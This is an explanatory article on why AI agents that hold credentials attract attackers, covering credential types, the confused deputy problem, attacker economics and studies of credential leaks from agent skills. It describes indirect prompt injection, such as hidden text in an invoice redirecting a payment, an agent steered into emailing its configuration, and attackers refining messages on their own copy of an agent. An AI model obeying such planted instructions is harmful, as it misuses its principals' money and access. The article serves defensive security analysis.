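# AI agents that hold credentials as targets for attackers

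## What credentials do AI agents hold, and what do those credentials allow?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read, write, run commands or make payments for someone. A chatbot can draft a letter to a supplier without access to any other system, but an agent that finds the supplier's invoice, checks it against the contract and pays it needs access to a mailbox, a file store and a payment system. Each of these requires some proof before it accepts a request. A credential is anything a system accepts as that proof, such as a password, an API key, a token or a private key. Companies now give agents all these kinds of credentials, sometimes with administrator rights or the power to spend money.

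According to one argument, attackers go after whoever has real access and care little about that person's or program's rank, so agents with credentials will become a preferred target. Whether this is right depends partly on which credentials agents hold and what an attacker could do with them.

An invented accounts agent at a mid-sized company will serve as an example throughout. It reads email from suppliers, opens a shared drive of contracts and purchase orders, holds a key to the company's cloud account so it can file its records there, and pays invoices of up to $10,000 without asking for approval.

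### One task, from request to payment

The accounts agent has two parts, a language model and an ordinary program wrapped around it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, describes how they divide the work. The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. The program, never the model, carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or stops for some other reason.

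Suppose someone in finance types "pay the invoices due this week". The program sends that sentence to the model, together with descriptions of the available tools. The model outputs a request to search the mailbox. The program sends a query to the mail service with the mailbox credential attached, then adds the text of the returned messages to the conversation. Once the input includes an invoice, the model outputs a request for the matching purchase order, and then a request to pay, with an amount and an account number. The program attaches the payment key, and the payment provider moves the money.

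The program uses the credential only when it contacts an outside service, so in principle the credential never needs to appear in the model's input. The payment provider receives only a valid key and a well-formed request. The request doesn't show whether the account number came from the finance department, a genuine invoice or a stranger's email.

### The kinds of credential

Most credentials an agent holds will work for anyone who has them. Jones and Hardt (2012), in the internet standard *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that any party possessing it can use in the same way as any other. Agents usually send the token as a line of text in the header of a web request. Anyone who copies that text gets the same access, and the owner may not notice because the original stays in place.

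| Credential | How long it lasts | What it permits | Can a thief reuse it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Password | Until someone changes it | Everything the account can do | Yes, unless login also requires a second factor |
| API key (a string that identifies a program to a service) | Usually until someone revokes it | Whatever the issuer attached to the key, often a whole account | Yes, unless the service accepts it only from certain network addresses |
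| OAuth access token | Minutes to hours | Stated permissions on an account at another service | Yes, until it expires |
| OAuth refresh token | Weeks, months or no fixed end | Obtaining new access tokens | Often, though some services also require the app's own secret |
| Session cookie (a site's record that a browser has logged in) | Minutes to months, as the site chooses | What the logged-in user can do on the site | Usually, and with no password or second factor |
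| Service account key (for an account that belongs to software and not to a person) | Often until someone revokes it | The roles an administrator gave the account | Yes |
| Payment credential (a card number or a payment provider's key) | Years for a card, until revoked for a key | Charges, refunds or payouts | Yes, subject to the provider's limits and fraud checks |

A credential's lifetime limits how long an attacker can use a stolen copy. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, issues access keys that do not expire. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* describes credentials that work almost identically but last from a few minutes to several hours. The accounts agent's cloud key could be either kind. If it is permanent, a copy that someone took in March still opens the account in November. For this reason, Jones and Hardt recommend that bearer tokens last an hour or less.

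OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, was meant to improve on sharing a password. The user approves a list of permissions, and the program gets an access token that covers only those. In Google's example, a token for its calendar service does not give access to the same person's contacts. An access token that expires after an hour would stop an agent partway through a long job, so services also issue refresh tokens, which the program exchanges for new access tokens as the old ones expire. Agents rely heavily on refresh tokens. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, notes that OAuth deployments often assumed short interactions, whereas an agent's task may run for a long time across several systems.

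In practice, the one-hour limit protects less than it seems to. The sample server response in Jones and Hardt's standard delivers a one-hour access token and a refresh token in the same message, and a program that stores one carelessly will probably do the same with the other. How useful a stolen refresh token is depends on the service. According to a comparison by WorkOS, which sells login software, Box's refresh tokens last 60 days and work once, while Dropbox documents no expiry and the user's approval stands until someone revokes it. Google's lapse after six months without use, according to the software company Nango, but an agent that checks email every morning will keep its token from lapsing this way. Single use can also make theft easier to notice, because if a thief uses the token before the agent does, the agent's copy stops working and someone may investigate.

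Permissions can be coarse even when a credential is restricted. The payment company Stripe lets its customers create restricted keys, which cover only certain kinds of operation. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, read the public code of Stripe's toolkit for agents and found that, within those limits, it passes along whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplied. Such a key can allow an agent to issue refunds, but it can't restrict the agent to refunding a particular customer $40 for a particular order.

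### Where the secrets sit

A secret can end up in the prompt or the conversation. A developer might write a key into the agent's standing instructions, an employee might paste a password into the chat, or the agent might open a file that contains a secret. The secret is then part of the text the model works from, and the model can repeat it. If the agent has a memory (notes it saves in one session and loads in another), the secret may turn up weeks later in an unrelated task.

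More often the secret is stored alongside the model, in a configuration file or an environment variable (a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts). This is partly by design. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, authorisation is optional, and tool servers that communicate with the agent through a local input-output channel are meant to take their credentials from the environment. That keeps the secret out of the conversation, but an agent with permission to run commands on the same machine can often print its environment variables with a single command. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes OAuth as the protocol's primary method for authorising agents' access. In practice,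 few servers may use it. A survey by the security firm Astrix found that only 8.5% of the protocol's servers did, though this figure comes second-hand from the software company Hyrax (2026) and predates the July 2026 revision.

A vault is a service that stores secrets in encrypted form, releases them to approved programs and logs each release. It doesn't fully remove the problem, because the program still needs a credential to open the vault and then holds the released secret in its working memory. An AI gateway is a server that passes requests to AI models and stores the keys for many of them, so that a company can track its spending or switch providers in one place. The accounts agent might reach its model through a gateway. Anyone who breaks into the gateway gets the keys of every team that uses it.

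### Nominal authority and effective access

The accounts agent has almost no nominal authority, which is the power that a title or a place on the organisation chart gives. Its effective access is what it can read, change or spend with its credentials: the suppliers' correspondence, the contracts, part of the cloud account, and $10,000 per invoice. The finance director, by contrast, may be responsible for the entire budget but have no login to the payment system.

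Agents get broad access mostly because it is hard to know beforehand what they will need. Ordinary software makes the same few calls every day, so an administrator can permit only those, but an agent chooses its steps as it works. Booth and colleagues list among their open questions how to establish least privilege (only the access that the task needs) when nobody can fully predict the required actions. Administrators may be tempted to grant broad access instead. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a hypothetical procurement agent similar to the accounts agent. It gets wide access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and its permissions are reviewed only on the day it starts.

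An agent's broad access matters more because people who can talk to the agent can sometimes use that access themselves. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who has no permission to open the personnel database and asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The agent has permission for administrative work. If it runs the query under its own permission, the employee gains access to the salaries without any administrator having decided to grant it.

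### The confused deputy

This kind of failure is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by Hardy, tells a story he calls nearly true about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics in a file there, so the operators let it write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named BILL, the file in SYSX that held the company's billing records. The operating system let the compiler overwrite those records because the compiler had permission to write to SYSX.

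According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when the operators later added the permission. Checking for the name BILL would have protected only one file out of many, and a rule against writing to SYSX would have blocked people who had legitimate reasons to write there. Hardy recommends using a capability, a single object that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who had none for BILL could not make the compiler write to it.

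*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) turns the story into a definition. Let *U* be a user, *D* a deputy, and (*o*, *r*) a privilege, that is, a right *r* over an object *o*. A confused deputy occurs when

- (*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*): the user lacks the privilege;
- (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*): the deputy has it;
- *U* sends *D* a request;
- *D* exercises (*o*, *r*) as a consequence.

These conditions do not require malice. Read literally, though, they are too broad, because they also fit services that work as intended, such as a program that lets people change their own passwords by writing to a file they cannot modify directly. Tymshare's case was a fault because nobody had meant the compiler's permission to be used that way. The usual term for this kind of permission is ambient authority. A program has it merely by running under a certain identity, and the system applies it to whatever the program tries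 to do, without any indication of which request it is for.

The accounts agent's payment key is ambient authority in this sense, but the agent can take its requests from any text it reads, rather than just a file name. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text before it. Its instructions and the material it is working on arrive in the same stream, and the model enforces no boundary between them. The post gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. For the accounts agent, the hidden instruction might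 be white text on a white page of a PDF invoice, giving a different bank account for the payment. All four conditions then hold: the sender cannot make payments from the company's account, the agent can, the sender supplies the text, and the agent pays.

Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers fixed it with queries that keep a user's text apart from commands. David C doubts that an equivalent fix for language models will come, and calls them "inherently confusable". The program around the model could still check for bad requests, but at present it often does very little. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of Stripe's toolkit and of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can call, but none checks the values in a call against a policy before running it unless the developer adds that check.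 In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's default code carried out a request that redirected payouts to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic wrote the model's bad output in advance, so the demonstration is evidence of what happens after a model has been fooled, but not of how often models are fooled.

The agent cannot do its job without the mailbox, but anyone who knows the address can write to it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an inbox is both a resource the agent needs permission to read and a channel through which outsiders can supply instructions.

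### Stealing and steering

An attacker can abuse the accounts agent by stealing a credential from it or by steering how the agent uses that credential. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), which analyses security in multi-agent systems, lists these as separate threats and describes steering as unintended use by an authorized agent.

A thief who copies the cloud key can use it without the agent, from any computer the cloud provider accepts connections from. The agent's instructions, list of tools and any checks in its program then no longer apply. The damage is limited by the key's scope, its lifetime and how fast someone revokes it. Similarly, the $10,000 limit restricts a thief who has the payment key only if the payment provider enforces it, because the thief can bypass the agent's own program.

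Someone who steers the agent can use the secret without learning it. The payment request comes from the usual machine with a valid key, and short-lived tokens offer little protection because the program fetches a fresh one whenever it needs to. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the resulting logs look legitimate, which delays detection. But the attacker can do only what the agent's tools can do. If the cloud key could delete every backup but the agent has only a tool for filing records, the attacker can only file records. The $10,000 limit on each invoice does apply here, but the number of invoices is not limited.

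An attacker who steers an agent with hidden instructions can also steal its credentials, by having it read its configuration file and email the contents. A credential broker adds the secret to a request after the agent has made it, so the agent would have no secret to send. However, the broker would still add the payment key if a forged invoice led the agent to request a payment.

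## How do attackers decide whom to attack?

A forged invoice might fool the accounts agent, but someone first has to think it worth sending. The argument that agents will become preferred targets is a claim about that decision. It runs as follows:

1. Attackers choose targets by expected return, which is what an attack brings in on average, less what it costs.
2. That return depends on the target's effective access and not on its nominal authority.
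3. AI agents hold valuable effective access.
4. AI agents are cheap to deceive.
5. So attackers will prefer AI agents to other targets.

The conclusion requires agents to be better targets than employees and ordinary software, not just worth attacking. That depends on facts about agents, such as how much access companies give them and how easily attackers can fool them. The first two premises are about attackers, and most of the evidence for them is older than today's agents.

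### What an attack has to earn

Security textbooks often imagine an attacker who keeps trying until something works. Cormac Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that this can't describe most people's situation. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, was writing when about two billion people used the internet. Even if two million of them had been attackers, users would still have outnumbered attackers a thousand to one. Most users also ignored most security advice and came to no regular harm. His explanation is that an attacker who wants money has to make a profit on average:

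E{G} − C > 0

Here E{G} is the average gain per attack, counting failures, and C is the average cost. The cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money.

Herley then divides attacks by how their cost grows. In a scalable attack, doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. Mass phishing is the standard example. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, the difference in cost between sending five million phishing emails and ten million is negligible once the attacker has the equipment. A targeted attack takes work for each victim, so its cost rises in proportion to the number of victims. An email that mentions the recipient's current project is targeted, because someone had to find out about the project. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from the name of a user's dog. This may occasionally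 open a bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they have to choose people who are worth more. According to Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, this works only if value is very concentrated and visible from outside. Wealth is concentrated enough, since fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. Access inside a company probably is too, because an attacker can usually do most of the possible damage with a few accounts. But access is much less visible, because a company's website shows job titles but not what each account can open.

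An attacker who can't see value directly has to guess, and Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, works out what the wrong guesses cost. He calls a target viable if the attacker can both succeed against it and extract the money. Rich people aren't necessarily viable: everyone knows who is on the Forbes list, but attacking them is not a reliable way to get rich. Let *d* be the fraction of the population that is viable, *C* the cost of an attack and *G* the net gain from a viable target. Attacking everyone pays only if

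d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable targets, the gain from a successful attack must be at least 99 times the cost of a failed one for attacking everyone to be profitable. Below that threshold the attacker must select targets, which gets harder very quickly as viable ones become rarer. In Herley's model, making them ten times rarer can cut the number of victims found a thousandfold. If one person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the attacker needs some outward sign that is about 500 times more common among viable people than among the rest. Few signs are that good. On the figures Herley cites, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times more common among women with cancer than among women without it.

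"Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" argues that an absurd story helps scammers choose their victims. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but each reply leads to a long correspondence. The absurd story puts off everyone who would have become suspicious later, so the scammer spends time only on people who are likely to pay.

Herley supports the first premise with arithmetic, not with records of attackers' choices. The argument explains well why so many careless people escape harm, but it covers only attackers who want money. Someone who wants to read a rival's files or deface a website has succeeded once they get in, whether or not they can make money from it.

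### Administrators as a means to an end

One record of how attackers choose targets is a series of posts that an official at the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, wrote on an internal discussion board in December 2012. One post was titled "I hunt sys admins". The Intercept, an American news site, published the posts in 2014 from the documents that Edward Snowden leaked.

The official was after extremists and foreign government employees. When one of them appeared on a new phone or data network, an early question was whether the agency could break into the computers of the people who ran it. "Sys admins are a means to an end," the official wrote. An administrator's machine might hold passwords, maps of the network and customer lists, which would help the agency reach the equipment that carried the target's calls. The Intercept notes that nobody suspected the administrators of a crime,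 and that GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, used the same hacking technique against network engineers at the Belgian telecoms company Belgacom.

This is a very direct statement of the second premise. The official also wrote that "the hardest part" was finding an administrator's personal webmail or Facebook account. The official's favourite tool, QUANTUM, required such an account. It planted malware by sending data that seemed to come from a genuine website such as Facebook. Public registries often list a contact for each network, but that is generally a work address on the administrator's own network, where QUANTUM was unlikely to succeed.

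The official therefore proposed to automate the search. The NSA already collected the settings of many routers, the devices that direct traffic between networks, when administrators managed them over an unencrypted connection. Those settings often list the internet addresses from which someone may log in, which probably belong to administrators. The agency could look for personal accounts in use at the same addresses and build a list of likely administrators for networks around the world before it needed any of them. In Herley's terms, this would make much of the work of a targeted attack scalable.

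The posts are the views of one official at one agency, and a state with a large budget can afford attacks that a criminal can't. Even for this agency, access wasn't the only factor in choosing targets. The tool also mattered, and an administrator with many passwords was a poor target if the agency couldn't identify a personal account belonging to them.

### The most attacked people are often the easiest to find

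Proofpoint, which sells email security, has data on a much larger number of ordinary attacks. It distinguishes a company's VIPs from its "very attacked people", who receive the most email threats or the most dangerous ones. Proofpoint's *Which of Your Users Are Being Targeted* (2019) describes the 20 most attacked inboxes at a healthcare provider over three months. They included those of the chief executive, a senior financial analyst, a vice president, many junior staff and some outside contacts, as well as several general inboxes. The only ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) went to the shared human resources address, where staff expect attachments from strangers.

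Proofpoint's *Protecting People* found that "very attacked people" across the company's customers faced roughly equal overall risk at every level of the hierarchy, although lower-level managers received nearly 8% more attacks than others.

Rank is a poor guide to whom attackers target, and access may be too. More than 20% of the highest-risk addresses in Proofpoint's data were generic aliases, which usually reach two or more people. Marketing and public relations staff were among the groups with the highest risk, though they rarely hold the passwords to anything important. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec19* (2019) reports a talk by Paul Down, a senior director at Proofpoint, who said that a PR manager typically tops the list of most attacked addresses because that address is on every website, while the chief executive is "a lot less targeted". He said attackers also write to addresses like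 accounts@ and sales@ because many people will see the message.

These figures count attempts that arrived by email. They don't show which attempts worked or what the attacker meant to do next, and a PR manager's account could be a first step towards a more valuable target. But the figures closely fit Herley's explanation that an attacker who can send a message with almost no effort has no reason to research the recipient, so the messages go to whoever is easy to reach. Attackers select people for their access when each attempt takes effort, as in the case of the NSA official. Deliberate targeting of organisations also seems to depend on what the victim holds. Virus Bulletin's *Research paper profiles victims of targeted attacks* (2015) summarises a study of targeted attacks that found the highest risk at large organisations in national security and international affairs.

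An agent that reads a public inbox can face both targeted and untargeted attacks. An accounts agent, for example, might be targeted because it can pay invoices. Since every supplier knows its email address, it would also receive many untargeted attacks, even if no attacker knew it existed.

### What buyers pay for stolen access

If an attacker's return depends on what an account can access, criminals should pay more for accounts that can do more. They trade accounts openly enough for us to check this. Initial access brokers break into company networks and sell the access, mostly to ransomware gangs. Their advertisements usually state the victim's country, industry and revenue, and the kind of account for sale.

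Most of the accounts belong to a Windows domain, a group of computers and users that a company manages together. Cyberint's *Initial Access Brokers Report* (2025) explains the usual levels. A domain user can reach whatever shared resources the company has granted that account. A local administrator can do anything on one machine, and a domain administrator can do anything on all of them. ZeroFox's *The Role of Initial Access Brokers in Ransomware Operations* (2026) gives these prices:

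| Access for sale | Price |
| --- | --- |
| Remote login to the company network, low privilege | $100–$2,000 |
| Domain user | $500–$5,000 |
| Local administrator | $1,000–$10,000 |
| Domain administrator | About $8,167 on average |
| Large enterprise or critical sector | $50,000 to over $100,000 |

Other estimates for the most expensive access are higher. *What It Costs to Hire a Hacker on the Dark Web* (Underhill, 2026) cites the security firm Deepstrike's estimate that domain or cloud administrator access costs tens of thousands of dollars.

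Brokers act as if privilege matters. Rapid7's *Compromise for Sale* (2025), a study of three forums, found that over 70% of listings offered user privileges as well as initial access. Rapid7 inferred that brokers stay in a network to look for privileges that will raise the price. Its *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) reports that in the second half of 2025, 42.9% of the privileges on offer were for domain users, 32.1% for domain administrators and 12.5% for local administrators.

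But the premium for privilege is modest. The price ranges overlap a good deal, and ZeroFox finds that high-value access sells for only about 2.5 times as much as the lower tiers. The victim's annual revenue affects the price more than anything else, partly because an administrator's account gives access to more at a large company than at a small one. Revenue also matters because a ransomware gang's earnings depend on what the victim can afford to pay, so the gang will pay extra for a rich victim even when the account is an ordinary one that needs further work.

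Average asking prices for access can mislead. Rapid7 reports a mean of $113,275 for late 2025, up from $2,726 a year earlier, but in between it added two forums to its sample, and one of them, DarkForums, had far higher prices than the rest. The mean on the other, RAMP, was just under $6,400. DarkOwl's *What Is Your Data Worth?* (2026) attributes the jump to a small number of very large listings and puts typical access at hundreds to a few thousand dollars. Cyberint similarly found that 58% of listings in 2024 were priced under $1,000. All these figures are asking prices, and nobody can hold the sellers to what they advertise. The most valuable deals may also be missing, because brokers increasingly make them in private.

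The same data suggests that attackers will accept a smaller prize if it is easier to get. Companies with revenue of $5 million to $50 million accounted for 60.5% of Cyberint's listings in 2024, up from 53% the year before, and Cyberint suggests that weaker defences explain the shift. In ZeroFox's data, the share of listings for companies with at least $100 million in revenue fell from 38.1% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2025. Attackers also often use easy ways to get in. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026), 43.9% of the incidents that the company handled in 2025 started with a valid account that had no second login factor. Most API keys and service account keys have no second factor either.

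SOCRadar's *Dark Web Price Index 2026* (2026) lists prices for stolen goods ranging from streaming accounts to medical records, but has no entry for an AI agent's credentials. A thief who stole an accounts agent's cloud key would presumably sell it as access to a cloud account, for whatever that account was worth.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple version of Herley's condition shows how the premises combine. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *V* what the attacker gets if it does, and *c* the cost of trying:

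return = pV − c

The following numbers are invented.

| Target | p | V | c | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive | 2% | $20,000 | $200 | $200 |
| Administrator | 2% | $200,000 | $500 | $3,500 |
| AI agent with the administrator's access | 5% | $200,000 | $5 | $9,995 |

The administrator is a better target than the executive because the administrator's account gives access to more, even though the attack costs more. The agent is a better target than the administrator, almost entirely because attacks on it succeed more often. Raising the success rate from 2% to 5% adds $6,000 to the return, while the lower cost of an attempt adds $495. The agent remains the better target until *p* falls below about 1.75%, so it would still be the better target if it were as hard to fool as the administrator.

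Reducing the agent's access lowers the attacker's return more. If the agent can reach only $10,000, the return drops to $495, well below the return from attacking the administrator. This is why least privilege helps even if agents remain as easy to deceive.

Limiting how much an attacker can take through each agent works less well against an attacker on a fixed budget, who cares about the return on each dollar. With $500, this attacker can make one attempt on the administrator, with an expected return of $3,500. The same money pays for 100 attempts on agents limited to $10,000 each, with an expected return of $49,500. The limit still reduces an individual company's losses, but the cheap attack stays attractive as long as there are plenty of agents to try.

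Low cost also weakens Herley's requirement that value be visible. An attack breaks even when *p* equals *c*/*V*, which is one success in 100 attempts for the executive, one in 400 for the administrator, and one in 40,000 for the agent with full access. If one success in 40,000 is enough, an attacker needn't find out which companies have an agent that pays invoices. The attacker can send the forged invoice to everyone, and the agents that can pay it will select themselves, much as the scammer's victims do. Herley's warning about scalable attacks would still apply, since anything sent to 40,000 companies is likely to attract the attention of defenders and competing criminals.

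The $200,000 value is probably the most questionable number in the table, because a broker who only wants to sell the access gets the market price. At ZeroFox's average of $8,167 for a domain administrator, the broker would lose about $337 on average by attacking the human administrator and earn about $403 by attacking the agent. If those prices are roughly right, brokers have little financial reason to research individual administrators but could make a modest profit from attacking agents.

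### One attack, many identical agents

Companies that use the same agent product may be running the same model with nearly the same instructions, so an attacker can spend heavily on a single message and spread the cost over many targets. This is harder with human administrators, whose habits and suspicions differ, because a story that fools one may not fool another. Suppose it takes $20,000 to develop a message that gives the 5% success rate above. The attacker would lose about $10,000 on average by sending it to one agent, but would earn an average of $979,500 by sending it to 100.

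That average leaves out a lot of risk because the outcomes are linked. Lohn (2026) observes in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that when attackers repeat one technique against a target, the attempts typically all fail or all succeed. The same should be true of one attempt on many copies of an agent. If the agents really are identical, the message fools none of them 19 times out of 20 and fools all 100 the remaining time.

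An attacker who can subscribe to the same product can improve those odds by testing messages on their own copy until one works before sending it. They can't practise this way on a copy of a particular administrator. The 5% would be the success rate of a first draft, and the finished message might succeed far more often.

In practice the copies are not perfectly identical. Companies give their agents different tools and instructions, and a model can respond differently to the same text on different occasions. The link between copies also helps the defence, since the vendor can fix a flaw for every customer at once. Layers of protection that fail independently help further. In Lohn's model, where each of *n* defences fails with probability *q* and attackers make *N* independent attempts, the chance of at least one breach is

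L = 1 − (1 − qⁿ)ᴺ

If ten weak defences each fail 43% of the time, independently of one another, the chance of a breach over five attempts is about 0.1%. Each additional defence of the same quality lets the company withstand more than twice as many attempts at the same risk. The risk is higher if one flaw gets past several defences at once, and an attacker with a copy to practise on has a good chance of finding such a flaw.

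### Cashing out, arrest and habit

Herley thought that most of the difficulty lay in collecting *V*, which the calculation treats as immediate. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves relied on money mules, people who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible route. Each mule could be used for only one or two transfers, and the supply of mules limited how much thieves could steal. If only one successful attack in ten produced money that the thief could keep, the return on the agent in the example would fall to $995, and the return on the administrator would fall to a loss of $100. Difficulty in cashing out therefore hurts expensive attacks most.

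Herley treated ransomware as one possible strategy among several, but it now supports a trade in access to company networks. SOCRadar finds that accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges sell at a premium because they give direct access to liquid funds, and it lists money-laundering services at about 2% of the sum laundered. This evidence suggests that an agent that can send irreversible payments is worth more to a thief than one that can only read files of the same nominal value.

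The risk of arrest has the opposite effect from difficulty in cashing out. If the risk grows with the number of attempts, it favours a few large attacks over many small ones. Suppose each attempt carries a one in 1,000 chance of a punishment that the attacker would pay $1 million to avoid. That takes $1,000 off the expected return from each attempt. The administrator is still worth attacking, at $2,500, but attacking the agent limited to $10,000 now loses $505. Criminals seem to respond to this risk. DarkOwl recounts that in 2025 the marketplace BreachForums shut down after police compromised it, and that the alleged administrator of another forum was arrested in Kyiv. ZeroFox counted about 370 public listings in the first quarter of 2026, against 620 a year earlier, though it thinks many sellers moved to private channels rather than stopping.

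Attackers also tend to choose targets that suit the methods they already use. The NSA official looked for targets that suited QUANTUM. In late 2025, as in the year before, remote desktop and VPN logins were the access types that Rapid7's researchers saw brokers advertise most often. A broker with a reliable method and regular buyers has little reason to learn a new one while the old one makes money, so a better target can go unexploited for some time. Switching is also hard because, according to Herley, attackers learn to recognise viable victims mainly by having found some. A criminal new to agents would have to fail repeatedly before knowing which messages work and which companies have given an agent access to anything worth stealing.

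## How do secrets leak out of an AI agent?

Many secrets leak when a developer or an agent doing ordinary work puts a key where other people can read it, such as in a public file. This does harm only if somebody collects the key, but an attacker who finds one that works doesn't have to deceive anyone, so the attack takes almost no effort. Other leaks happen only after an attacker acts, by publishing a malicious add-on, infecting a computer or sending the agent an email with hidden instructions. Better habits and safer defaults would prevent most of the ordinary leaks, but not all of those that an attacker causes.

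### Debug output

A very common leak starts with a line of code that prints a secret to the screen. Programmers add such lines to check that a login works, then forget to remove them. In most software the printed text goes to the programmer's own terminal, but in an agent it goes into the conversation with the rest of the tool's result. If the accounts agent's mail tool prints its access token after logging in, the agent may repeat the token to anyone who asks what the tool returned.

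*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. A skill often runs with all the access of the program that loads it, so it has the ambient authority that caused Tymshare's trouble. The researchers took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a large public marketplace, on 12 February 2026 and narrowed down its 170,226 skills in stages.

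| Stage | What the researchers did | Skills left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | Drew a stratified random sample of one skill in ten | 17,022 |
| Keyword search | Searched instructions and code for words and formats typical of credentials | 8,679 |
| Static analysis | Kept instructions that mentioned sending or storing a credential or contained manipulative phrases, and code that passed a credential to a function that sends, logs or saves data | 3,156 |
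| Sandbox test | Ran each skill with fake credentials and monitored the network, files and printed output | 1,427 |
| Manual review | Compared what each skill did with what its documentation promised | 520 |

The sandbox was an isolated container running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each fake credential carried a marker unique to one skill, so the researchers could trace any leak to its source. They ran every skill three times on its advertised task and three times with hostile instructions planted in material it read, such as a web page. They then manually reviewed any skill that showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or one hostile run. Most of these skills were harmless, including 907 that sent a credential only where their documentation said they would.

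The remaining 520 skills were 3.1% of the sample. Chen and colleagues judged 83 of them malicious and 437 careless. The careless skills had 1,371 faults, 1,007 of which (73.5%) exposed credentials or other sensitive values in printed output. One skill for Google's office software printed both its access token and its refresh token, so anyone who saw the output might keep access long after the access token expired.

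The paper's abstract describes 89.6% of leaked credentials as immediately exploitable. In the detailed results, this figure is the share of skills (466 of 520) that exposed a credential through some channel while running. The other 54 had keys only in their source code. The leaked credentials were fake and nobody logged in with them, and a token in the model's context still has to reach an attacker. Only 68 skills actively sent credentials to one.

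Chen and colleagues also describe these leaks as happening in normal use, but in their tests, 237 of the careless skills leaked reliably only when the researchers fed them hostile text. Another 200, a little over 1% of the sample, leaked reliably with no attacker involved. The true figure may be higher, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and did not track a secret after the code copied it to another variable. It may also differ on other marketplaces.

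A developer can stop this kind of leak by deleting the print statement. Chen and colleagues also recommend that the agent's program remove anything that looks like a credential from a tool's output before adding it to the conversation. This filter would cover every skill that prints credentials, but it would probably miss ordinary passwords because they have no recognisable format.

### Keys in code, and copies that outlast the fix

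The next most common fault was a key written directly into a skill's code or documentation, where everyone who downloads the skill can read it. Chen and colleagues found 249 such faults in 107 skills. About 72% of the cases had signs of AI assistance in their development records, and the researchers suggest that coding assistants are spreading the practice. Their suggestion is hard to judge without knowing how much of the marketplace's other code had AI help.

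A better comparison comes from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual report by GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets. In 2025, 3.2% of the public code changes that developers made with Claude Code contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. By December, though, the leak rate for Claude Code had fallen to about the human level.

After Chen and colleagues reported the keys they found, developers removed nearly all of them (the paper gives both 91.6% and all 107 repositories). The same keys remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of a project made by other people. Deleting a line from the original doesn't change the forks, and their owners may never hear about the problem. Malicious code persists in the same way. The researchers found one payload in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names.

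The reliable remedy is to revoke the key at the service that issued it, which makes every copy useless, but many owners don't. GitGuardian rechecked leaked secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026. It says this is because a key is hard to replace once a company has copied it into many systems, any of which might stop working.

### Configuration, instructions and memory

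GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The number of code changes grew by 43%, so there were fewer new secrets per change. But the number of new secrets for AI services grew by 81%, to about 1.28 million.

GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, and 2,117 of them worked when it checked. Of the working secrets, 19.2% were Google API keys and 14% were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases. The configuration files list the tool servers an agent can use and how to log in to them. Popular setup guides show the key pasted into the file, and a developer who follows one may later publish the file with the rest of the project. The simplest protection is to keep the secret out of the file and have the program fetch it from a vault.

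Developers also paste keys into the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of each session. *The New .env*, a study by the security company Radware, scanned about 100,000 of these files on GitHub and confirmed about 100 valuable secrets, plus some 300 lesser ones such as test passwords. Few of the files contained secrets, but 60% of the keys the researchers could test still worked. Unlike in the skills study, people seem to have added most of the secrets by hand, since at most 16% of the changes that introduced one showed signs of AI authorship.

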